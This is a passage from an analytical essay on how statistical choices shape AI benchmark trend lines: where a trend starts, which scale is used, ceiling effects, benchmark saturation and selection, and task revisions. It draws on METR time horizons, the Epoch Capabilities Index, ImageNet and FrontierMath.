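That last figure assumes that the errors in all 36 results are independent. Errors in successive records aren't, partly because a system enters the series only by beating the previous record. If a lucky score sets the record, the next entry has to be better or luckier still.

Neighbouring records also tend to come from related models. GPT-5 Pro belongs to the same family as GPT-5, and o3-pro to the same family as o3. If a family is unusually good at the tasks in a benchmark, all its members will lie above the trend. Models of the same generation are scored on many of the same tests, so a quirk in the tests can raise or lower the whole generation's scores. An error that affects all models equally would not change the slope, but one that favours newer models would make it too steep.

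If the correlation between errors fades steadily with time, N results are worth roughly N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring errors. With ρ at 0.5, the 36 monthly results are worth about 12, and the standard error rises from 0.19σ to 0.33σ. Dense data still help, because this is less than half the standard error from three independent yearly points.

Daily values make this problem much worse. The 18 records in the September table become 1,184 daily values, and a program that treated these as independent would report a standard error about eight times smaller, even though they contain no new measurements. Epoch AI accounted for this when it checked how much its results depended on individual points. It dropped one model at a time from the release data, but dropped blocks from the daily data, each covering 10% of the series.

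### Choosing where the trend starts

An analyst's choice of where to start the trend can change the estimated speed severalfold. In January 2026, METR calculated the time horizon's doubling time over three periods, using both its older set of tasks and its enlarged one. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Doubling time in days, older tasks | Doubling time in days, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
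|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The growth column is calculated from the doubling times. On the newer tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Another year of growth would raise that to about 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and 93 hours at the rate since 2024.

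A real speed-up would produce this pattern, but so could a favourable choice of periods. All three periods include the models released since 2024, so the rows aren't three independent pieces of evidence. The shortest period also has the least certain slope. If models are released at a constant rate, the error in the slope is about five times as large for a period a third as long. METR has more models from recent years, which partly makes up for this, but its newer measurements include only 11 record-setting models.

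The apparent speed-up disappears with an even later starting point. The figures below are calculated from METR's newer estimates for one earlier model and Claude Opus 4.5, assuming steady doubling in between.

| Starting model | Released | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 151 days |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 116 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 113 days |
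| o3 | April 2025 | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 188 days |

The doubling time doesn't keep falling as the window gets shorter. A trend that starts with GPT-5 shows progress back at its old pace, though this is very weak evidence because the estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each lie inside the other's confidence interval. Starting with the later of the two GPT-4 versions makes progress look faster, because they have nearly the same horizon and the later start leaves out eight months without progress. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the fastest trend is selecting a maximum, much like a developer who publishes the best of several private tests.

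METR's confidence intervals don't cover this choice. They come from resampling the tasks and runs, and show how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks. METR's actual change of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old figures for the earliest models.

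The newest models affect the trend most when the window is short, and their horizons are hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. If the newest horizon is too high by a factor of two, a line from the first model to the last will be too steep by half a doubling a year over a two-year window, and by a sixth of a doubling a year over six years.

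There are two reasons to take the 2024 start date seriously. The paper that introduced the time horizon suggested in March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, so nobody chose that date to fit the models released later. Also, on the newer tasks, the interval since 2023 lies just below the older interval for the whole period, although the two estimates share models and use different tasks. A proper test would fit the models before and after the suspected change separately, and correct for any search over possible dates.

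The same issue affects METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the case for a lasting speed-up depends on including unreleased models. He thinks one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. The size of the speed-up also depends on when the baseline starts. In Epoch AI's September table, the industry-wide record rose by about 14.3 points a year over that baseline period. If the baseline began in March 2023, the rate would be 9.2 points a year, and a speed twice the first rate would be about three times the second.

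## Does the choice of scale decide whether progress looks fast or slow?

When Constantin withdrew her claim that progress on ImageNet was slowing, she replaced accuracy with the negative logarithm of the error rate. She wrote that progress on that scale was roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

### The ImageNet winners on two scales

ImageNet's organizers held an image classification contest every year from 2010 to 2017, then retired it. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winners up to 2014. The official ImageNet results cover 2015 and 2016, and a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), adds the 2017 winner.

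A simple way to put these errors on a logarithmic scale is to count how many times the error has halved, starting from 100%:

halvings = −log₂(error)

An error of 50% is one halving from 100%, 25% is two and 12.5% is three. Constantin's negative logarithm may use a different base, but that only changes the unit.

| Year | Winner's error | Gain in accuracy, points | Halvings | Gain in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
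| 2010 | 28.2% | | 1.83 | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 2.61 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 3.10 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 3.90 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 4.81 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 5.06 | 0.25 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 5.47 | 0.41 |

Accuracy rose by 16.5 points in the three years to 2013 and by 8.7 points in the next three, so progress measured in points slowed by about half. On a logarithmic scale of error, progress sped up by about half, from 1.27 halvings in the first period to 1.97 in the second. It is fair to call the whole logarithmic series roughly linear, even though error fell faster in its second half.

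How large the 2012 jump looks also depends on the scale. In accuracy, it is nearly twice as large as any other year's gain. In halvings of the error rate, the gains of 2014 and 2015 are both larger. The 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet, also had a version that was trained on extra data and reached an error of 15.3%. Using that figure raises the 2012 gain to 0.75 halvings, still less than the 0.91 of 2015.

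From 2010 to 2016, a straight line fits both scales about equally well, accounting for 95% of the variance in accuracy and 97% of the variance in halvings, so the fit doesn't settle which scale is better. Extended to 2017, the accuracy line predicts an impossible 104.9%. The halvings line predicts an error of 1.9%, and the winner got 2.25%. That's a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale for forecasting this contest, though one more year is a weak test.

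Progress on some benchmarks still slows down on a logarithmic scale. Constantin also looked at MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. The best error roughly halved within five years, from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4%. It then took roughly another fifteen years, about three times as long, to nearly halve again to 0.21%.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The theory of measurement distinguishes scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

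An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. Any change that preserves the order is allowed, so 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 2, 50. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. The only allowed changes are multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so the only allowed change is multiplying by a positive constant.

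Suppose three yearly scores are y₁, y₂ and y₃, in rising order. Progress was faster in the second interval if

y₃ − y₂ > y₂ − y₁

Changing the units or zero point of an interval scale multiplies every difference between scores by the same positive number. This doesn't affect whether progress was faster in one period than in another, or whether it was twice as fast. But if only the order of the scores is meaningful, a transformation that preserves the order can put the middle score anywhere between the outer two, so progress can appear to speed up, slow down or stay steady. Calling one system twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Celsius doesn't have one, so a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

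The transformations don't have to be exotic. Here is an invented benchmark on which the best system scores 50%, then 75%, then 90%:

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 50 | 75 | 90 | 25 | 15 | slows |
| Log odds | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | holds steady |
| Halvings of error | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 | speeds up |

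Log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so they rise by the same amount each time that ratio triples, whether from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 9.

Each scale suits some purpose. If every correct answer is worth a dollar, percent correct is the right scale. If somebody has to find and repair every mistake, the right measure may be how often the error rate halves. Log odds treat each question as an opponent the system beats or loses to, as in chess ratings. We can't tell from the scores which of these scales measures "AI progress".

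### Slopes near the ceiling

Percentages have a particular problem near 100%, because even a system that keeps improving runs out of points to gain. In the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a system's expected score p on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steep the curve is. The slope of this curve is αp(1 − p), which is 0.25α at a score of 50%, 0.09α at 90% and 0.029α at 97%. The same small gain in capability therefore adds less than an eighth as many points at 97% as at 50%. The curve is just as flat near zero. If capability rises steadily from far below a benchmark's difficulty to far above it, the score will seem to accelerate and then slow down.

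The value of α depends on how designers choose the questions. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark with a thousand questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to capability near that level, but barely sensitive at other levels. If the difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. Epoch AI plots the fitted curves for the benchmarks in its index and notes that those with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly.

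Logarithms help only if the true ceiling is known. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 percentage points of the ImageNet error come from wrong or ambiguous labels that no system could match. Subtracting them changes the gains of the last three years a lot:

| Year | Halvings gained, total error | Halvings gained, after subtracting 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.91 | 1.58 |
| 2016 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
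| 2017 | 0.41 | 1.99 |

Progress in 2017 was less than half that of 2015 without the subtraction, but greater with it. Epoch AI's model includes extra terms for benchmarks where guessing earns points or flawed questions make a score of 100% impossible, but someone has to estimate those limits.

### The Y-axis argument

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that this trouble affects most plots of benchmark scores, including those far from their ceiling. The argument has four premises:

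1. Looking for speed-ups, interpreting slopes and extending trends all assume that equal differences in score are equal amounts of progress.
2. A typical benchmark is a grab-bag of tasks, scored by the fraction completed, so the score depends on which tasks the designers picked and how they weighted them.
3. These choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. If many tasks have about the same difficulty, a system that reaches that difficulty gains many points at once.
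4. Nobody understands the distortion in existing benchmarks well enough to undo it.

If all four hold, the shape of the curve mostly reflects the benchmark. Lizka still thinks scores can roughly rank systems and show when one passes a milestone.

Lizka's example is FrontierMath, a benchmark that had 300 hard mathematics problems in its main tiers. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 newly solved problems. The system may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems needed. The score is the same either way, so one has to look at the problems to tell which happened.

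Which of two models is better at mathematics can even depend on how much weight the hardest problems deserve. In December 2025, one model solved about 40% of the problems in the main tiers and 20% in a harder fourth tier, while another solved about 60% and 5%.

The first premise is just the requirement for an interval scale, and the second describes how people build most benchmarks. Lizka admits not knowing how large the distortion is. Lizka's evidence is that different benchmarks don't seem to jump or plateau at the same time, but Lizka hadn't checked this systematically. So the argument shows that a change in slope could come from the choice of tasks, but not that it usually does.

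Lizka is less worried about measures in natural units, such as METR's time horizon, an agent's profits or the time people save by working with AI. Game ratings also have units that come from the activity itself, though we can infer little else from a rating in Go. A mix of different tasks may also work if its designers chose them on a clear principle. Lizka cites GDPval, which is meant to be a representative sample of knowledge work. Its judges compare AI and human results without knowing which is which.

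Lizka considers combining many benchmarks a less promising solution because their distortions may not be independent. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only about three separate pieces of evidence.

### One ability, plotted as a line or an exponential

Gregory Lewis (2026) doesn't accept these exceptions. In *General capability*, an essay published on 4 August, he argues that no existing measure, including game ratings and time horizons, is an interval scale of AI capability.

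Lewis separates two steps, one from the score to whatever the test measures and one from there to what people care about. Chess ratings work well for the first step, because a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, whether the opponent is a beginner or a master. But this makes the rating an interval scale of winning, which isn't quite the same as being good at chess. The best chess programs never lose to people, mostly because they never make a clear mistake, but Lewis doubts that this makes them thousands or millions of times better at chess.

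The ECI also has trouble with the first step, because its intervals depend on the assumed curve. With the logistic curve, going from 50% to 75% on a benchmark takes as much capability as going from 75% to 90%. With a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the second gain takes 40% less capability than the first. The data don't settle which is right. Lewis cites a comparison in the paper behind the index, in which the logistic curve had an R² (the share of variation in the scores it explained) of 0.864 and the cut-off line 0.868.

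He considers this a minor problem because the index would look much the same overall with either curve. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and steepness. If a chess test, a science quiz and a coding test may each have a different shape, the data establish the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The time horizon looks very different on a chart. The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon, plotted in hours, sweeps upward as an exponential. But METR's model for the chance of success on a task has almost the same form as Epoch AI's:

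chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. Log h replaces capability, and log t replaces difficulty. If log h rises steadily, h grows exponentially.

Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. On the September 2026 table, the record rose by 13.6 points a year, which by this conversion is 2.7 doublings a year, or one every 134 days. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days. Because the conversion comes from comparing the two measures, their agreement isn't independent evidence, but it does show that the straight line and the exponential are nearly the same result on different axes.

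Lewis found a similar relationship with METR's raw scores. Each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon, so a plot of the percentage completed looks about as straight as a plot of the horizon's logarithm.

Taking the horizon in hours literally as a measure of capability has strange consequences. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (METR has revised this figure more than once) and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on this scale one product update was a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

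The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the problem doesn't depend on one model. Lewis finds the same pattern between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on both horizons, and any quantity that keeps doubling at a steady rate grows more in slightly over one doubling time than in all the time before.

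Lewis suspects that the trend is exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder, and a more skilled person needs the same fraction of a less skilled person's time at every difficulty. Research on human response times fits this pattern. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired on tasks from METR's codebase, though few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the time horizon tracks ability more closely than the horizon itself, so steady doubling means steady improvement. He also allows for the opposite view, that time is what matters and our intuitions compress it, as our ears compress loudness.

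### What the defenders say

Epoch AI says its scale is linear in a useful sense. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI doesn't claim that other things people care about change linearly with ECI scores.

It is hard to check whether an index matches how impressive people find each advance. The research behind the index estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but in an informal check, many people had found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that they had too little data on the older models. The published index now starts in 2023. Lewis thinks the intervals come from the model behind the index and need not match anyone's impressions.

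He concedes that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the power of 250, but he considers that far too weak a standard. It may still be enough for someone who claims only that progress was much slower in one period than in another. That claim needs a scale that isn't distorted enough to reverse so large a difference, not a perfect interval scale.

In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one reader argued that the index is more likely to be linear than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because it draws on more varied data. Epoch AI acknowledged there that the index has no human baseline and no value that corresponds to human-level AI. The time horizon is narrower but easier to interpret.

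The main defence of METR's unit is that hours of skilled work mean something even to a person who has never seen the test. The unit is still imprecise. METR says that using the ordinary average of people's times, instead of the geometric mean, would lengthen the task times by about 25%. Making every task 25% longer would also make every horizon 25% longer, so the doubling time wouldn't change, but it would change if the percentage error grew with task length.

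The natural unit also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In a follow-up, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. METR also doesn't endorse the literal reading that Lewis attacks. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work one can automate, because an assistant that needs help half as often will probably have more complicated failures.

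A comment on *How to game the METR plot* calls it a bit circular to assume that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale of competence and then find that competence rises linearly on it. This is a fair objection to treating the straight line as a discovery about competence, but the choice of scale doesn't account for the doubling. If the horizon had grown by a fixed number of minutes each year, or stopped growing, the logarithmic plot would have shown a flattening curve.

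Lewis prefers, with reservations, economic measures such as revenue and what customers will pay. These have real units, but that doesn't make it safe to extend a trend. One reader replied that by this measure Anthropic's revenue will equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

Another reader pointed out that even temperature isn't linear in everything, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. In this reader's view, scientists and engineers decide which outcome they need to predict, look for measurements that predict it, and keep checking that they still do. In a small test of this kind on the ImageNet winners, halvings of the error predicted the next result, but accuracy didn't.

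### Readings that survive a change of scale

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale, because they use only the dates and the order of the scores. If a system passed a certain level in 2015, it did so on every scale that preserves that order.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measures how long AI took to go from beating untrained people to beating trained ones. Five untrained people took the ImageNet test and had a median accuracy of 81%, which the contest winner first beat in 2012. The better of two trained annotators had an accuracy of 94.9%, which AI systems beat in 2015. Crossing the range took three years, whether one plots the scores as percentages or logarithms.

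The levels are less certain than the arithmetic. The five people ranged from 74% to 89%, so AI could have reached the untrained level anytime from 2011 to 2014. We also can't conclude that AI moved faster through this range than before it. AI Impacts counts more than 14 years from early image classifiers to the untrained level, but we would need to know how far apart the levels are to compare the two speeds.

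The order of results can also show that one was unusual. In 2012, every team except AlexNet's had a higher error than the 2011 winner's 25.8%. In 2013, nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4%. Changing the scale changes how large AlexNet's improvement looks, but not the order of these results.

The lag between two companies' models is the same on any scale that preserves the order of scores. If one company's model matches another's score nine months later, the lag is nine months on every such scale. Lags stop being informative near a benchmark's maximum score, where everyone catches up because scores can't go higher.

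| Reading | Example | Survives any order-preserving change of scale? |
|---|---|---|
| One system beat another | The 2015 winner beat the 2014 winner | Yes |
| Scores passed a fixed level by a date | Trained human level in 2015 | Yes |
| Time between two levels, or a lag | Three years from untrained to trained level | Yes |
| Progress sped up or slowed down | Slower after 2013 in accuracy, faster in halvings | No |
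| One year had the largest gain | 2012 in accuracy, 2015 in halvings | No |
| A straight line predicts a future score | 104.9% accuracy or 1.9% error in 2017 | No |
| One system is twice as capable, or AI is halfway to a goal | Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.5 | No |

A reading that fails this test can still be reasonable, but whoever makes it has to justify the scale. ImageNet progress was slower in 2016 than in 2015 in accuracy, log odds and halvings, even after subtracting the hypothetical 2 points. Some order-preserving scale would reverse that, but anyone who used it would have to explain why going from 96.4% to 97.0% was a bigger step than going from 93.3% to 96.4%.

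## How do the choice and replacement of benchmarks shape the curve?

Stanford University's AI Index compares the best result on each of dozens of benchmarks with the previous year's best. Its 2023 edition reported very small gains on most of the benchmarks. It came out on 3 April 2023, 20 days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Old benchmarks make progress look small

It's easy to misread the Index's finding as a claim that AI had stalled, but the wording was narrower. The report called year-over-year improvement on many benchmarks marginal. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview published the same day, Vanessa Parli of the Index's steering committee said the team had seen "minimal progress" on the majority of them. Her example was ImageNet, on which the best system had an accuracy of 91% in 2021 and the record rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. (This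 accuracy allows one guess per photograph, so it isn't comparable with the five-guess errors from the ImageNet contest.)

Both statements compare results from 2022 with earlier ones, so they don't cover GPT-4. Parli explained that the benchmarks had saturated, leaving almost no room for improvement, and concluded that researchers might need newer and more comprehensive ones.

The lowest error rate on ImageNet fell from 9.0% to 8.9% in 2022. Progress that year looks no better on a logarithmic scale, where the drop is less than a fiftieth of the distance covered by halving the error rate. We can't tell from the scores whether systems had stopped getting better at recognizing images or whether wrong labels on some photographs kept the scores from improving.

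The Index team analysed about 50 benchmarks and printed a little over 20, leaving some out because their scores had barely changed. The printed charts therefore probably showed more progress than the full set would have.

Meanwhile, language models were improving a lot. On the scale that preceded the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Ho and colleagues put an early GPT-3 model at 1.0 and GPT-4 at 1.6. Later record-setting models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the 0.6-unit gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equals about a year of later progress. The GPT-3 estimate rests on little data, but whatever the true size of the gain, a chart of nearly saturated benchmarks would have missed most of it.

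### New benchmarks start near zero

New benchmarks have the opposite bias, because their designers usually pick tasks that current models fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives two examples: HellaSwag (2019), a common-sense test, and Humanity's Last Exam (2025), a set of expert-level questions. The designers of both filtered their questions against the best models of the time.

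Filtering out questions that a current model solves can make scores rise even if no model improves. Suppose designers have 100 candidate questions. The best current model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. The designers let it try each question once and keep only the ones it fails, so it starts with a score of zero. The test then contains the 40 questions it never solves and about 10 of the uncertain ones. If the same model takes the test again, it will probably solve about 5 of these 50 questions and score about 10%.

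An equally good rival model gains even more if its failures are unrelated to the first model's. It will solve about half the questions on the finished test, just as it would have solved half of the original 100. When it takes the test, the plotted record jumps from 0 to 50%, even though the rival is no better than the first model.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

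That is a real and very large improvement at solving these problems. But it is weak evidence about whether mathematical ability improved faster than in earlier years, because a benchmark where scores start near zero can't measure earlier progress. GPT-2 and GPT-4 might both have scored zero on it, despite the large difference in their abilities.

The speed of the rise also partly reflects how hard the benchmark was for the models. One of the models in Lizka's comparison had solved about 20% of Tier 4 by December 2025. If we treat this as the record, the score rose by 3 points a month in the first five months and by nearly 9 points a month in the next nine. But scores near zero rise slowly even when capability improves steadily. In log odds, the score rose less than twice as fast in the second period as in the first, and that comparison depends heavily on the last one or two problems.

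A single chart that covers many benchmarks can show both biases. Scores on the old benchmarks level off at the top, which can look like a slowdown, while scores on each new one climb steeply from the bottom, which can look like rapid progress. If the person drawing the chart drops benchmarks once they saturate, only the steep lines remain.

### What happens to most benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that gathered results from published papers. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few to draw much of a curve.

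The researchers then took the records with at least five entries over at least a year and used a clustering program to group them by shape. Some benchmarks had several measures, so there were 1,079 curves for 654 benchmarks.

| Shape of the record | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| A plateau, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

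Requiring five entries leaves out benchmarks on which the record stopped after two or three improvements, so plateaus are probably more common than in the table. Not every plateau is final, though. More than a fifth of the curves had the third shape, in which progress appears stuck and then rises sharply.

A plateau can have three causes, which look the same on a plot. Scores may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, methods may have stopped improving, or researchers may have lost interest and stopped submitting results. Interest is very uneven across benchmarks. The most popular 22% of the language datasets that first had results in 2018 appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

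Missing results can also make steady progress look like a plateau followed by a jump. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets and found new records in 14 of them. They estimated from this that Papers With Code had captured about a third of all record-setting papers. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half, but either way the curves are missing many intermediate steps. The researchers thought sudden rises reflected both the limitations of benchmarking and real bursts in capability.

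To compare benchmarks with different units, they expressed each new record as a share of the benchmark's total improvement:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

Measuring each gain as a share of the benchmark's total gain so far makes a benchmark that has gained 2 points appear to have progressed as much as one that has gained 60. Each new record also changes the shares assigned to earlier gains. If a record goes from 50 to 60 and then 65, the first step accounts for 67% of the progress. If the next system scores 95, that step's share falls to 22%.

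### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of which model developers use in their own reports. They measured how tightly the top five models cluster. Their index takes the gap between first and fifth place, divides it by the gap's standard error, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

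The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. They treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that size doesn't dominate the result. If the top model scores 80% on a 500-question test and the fifth-ranked model scores 77%, for example, using √500, or about 22 questions, gives the gap a standard error of 12 points and a saturation index of 0.94, which counts as very high. Using all 500 questions would reduce the standard error to 2.6 points and the index to 0.26, which counts as low.

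The index also ignores how far the scores are from 100%. A benchmark with five models clustered at 20% would count as saturated, although a new method might still raise the score a lot. The researchers define this as stagnation rather than saturation, but admit that the two are hard to separate in practice.

They compared the index with other properties of the benchmarks:

| Property | Finding | Reason for caution |
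|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five | The trend was not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated | The number of questions is part of the index |
| Private test questions | No clear difference from public ones | Only 8 of the 60 were private |
| Questions written by experts | Less saturated than crowdsourced ones | Crowdsourced benchmarks were older |
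| Open-ended answers | No clear difference from multiple choice | |

The result about size follows partly from the method, because more questions reduce the estimated noise and so lower the index. It is still useful, since a larger test can separate models that a small one can't. The result about private questions is more surprising. Keeping questions private should prevent leaked answers from raising scores, but it doesn't stop models from becoming good at the task. With only eight private benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from privacy.

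None of these properties guarantees that a benchmark will remain useful in a long-term plot. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, more than two in five were already saturated.

### Questions about recent events favour recent models

One way to avoid both saturation and leaked answers is to keep writing new questions. Ott and colleagues suggest such "living benchmarks", though they doubt these will be practical enough for wide use. But new questions may be biased against older models if they draw on material too recent for those models to have learned in training, such as this year's news or the latest version of a software library.

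Suppose a test has questions about events spread evenly over 2023, 2024 and 2025. Four models are equally good. Each correctly answers 80% of the questions about events before its training data ends and 20% of those about later events.

| Training data ends | Score on the whole test | Score on questions from before that date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 20% | no questions |
| December 2023 | 40% | 80% |
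| December 2024 | 60% | 80% |
| December 2025 | 80% | 80% |

The scores rise by exactly 20 points a year only because each later model could have read about more of the test. If testers had asked each model about the year before its training data ended, all four would have scored 80%.

The rising scores are the right measure for some purposes. For example, a programmer who needs help with this year's software will be better off with the newest model. But the rise shouldn't count as evidence that models are getting better at reasoning or programming in general, and it will continue as long as developers keep updating the training data.

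### When the tasks change but the name stays the same

Benchmarks also change while they are in use. Designers correct errors, remove bad questions and add harder ones. Protein structure prediction contests use new proteins every time.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath after addressing errors in 42% of its problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a model had solved 24 of the original 50, or 48%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would rise to 24 out of 43, or 56%. If it had solved all seven, its score would fall to 17 out of 43, or 40%. Removing the problems could therefore move the model's score about 8 points in either direction, even though its answers stayed the same.

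Removing faulty problems also raises the highest possible score. A score of 97.6% means solving 42 of the 43 remaining problems. If errors had made the seven removed problems impossible to get right, the same performance would have earned only 42 out of 50, or 84%. But the revision can't explain most of the rise since 2025. At launch, 5% meant two or three problems, and three problems would be 6% of the old set or 7% of the new one.

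Atari games present the same difficulty in another form. Researchers test a program on dozens of these video games, which have very different scoring systems, so they usually convert each result into a percentage of human performance:

normalized score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

They then report the average or the median, which is the middle value. The figures below are for an invented program that scores 1500, 300, 120, 60 and 0 on five games.

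| Games included | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 396 | 120 |
| Without its best game | 120 | 90 |
| Without its worst game | 495 | 210 |
| All five, plus two more on which it scores 0 | 283 | 60 |

The program is the same in every row, yet its summary score ranges from 60% of human performance to nearly five times human performance. The average mostly reflects the program's enormous score in one game. If a new version doubled that score and stayed the same elsewhere, the average would rise from 396 to 696. If it instead reached half the human level in the game it had always failed, the average would rise only to 406. The median wouldn't change in either case.

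DeepMind's 2015 paper on its DQN program used 49 games, while many later papers used 57. Anyone plotting both sets of results on one line should recalculate all the scores using only the games they have in common, and ideally show how many of those games each program plays at human level.

### METR's new tasks and its corrected formula

METR has changed both the tasks and the calculation behind its time horizon. For Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the description or estimated human time of another 53. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that models could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

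METR also changed the software it uses to run the models, and tried to separate the effect of this change from that of the new tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old tasks and software. Its horizon fell to 78 minutes with the new software alone, but rose to 119 minutes with both the new software and the new tasks. Three models that METR ran on the new tasks had almost the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that most of the revision came from the change in tasks and random variation between runs.

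The new tasks made the curve steeper because they lowered the values of old models and raised those of recent ones. The table below gives a doubling time calculated from two models, a version of GPT-4 (November 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Tasks used | GPT-4 horizon | GPT-5 horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks for both | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 159 days |
| New tasks for both | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 109 days |
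| Old tasks for GPT-4, new tasks for GPT-5 | 8.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 138 days |

The last row shows the result of adding new measurements to an old spreadsheet. Here it falls between the other two rows, but a mixed series can also give a result outside the range of the two consistent ones. For example, from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 3.1 on the old tasks and 2.6 on the new ones, but mixing them gives 3.4.

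Changing the tasks also changed when progress appeared to happen. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the first version's on the old tasks, which looked like clear progress within a year, but the two are almost equal on the new tasks.

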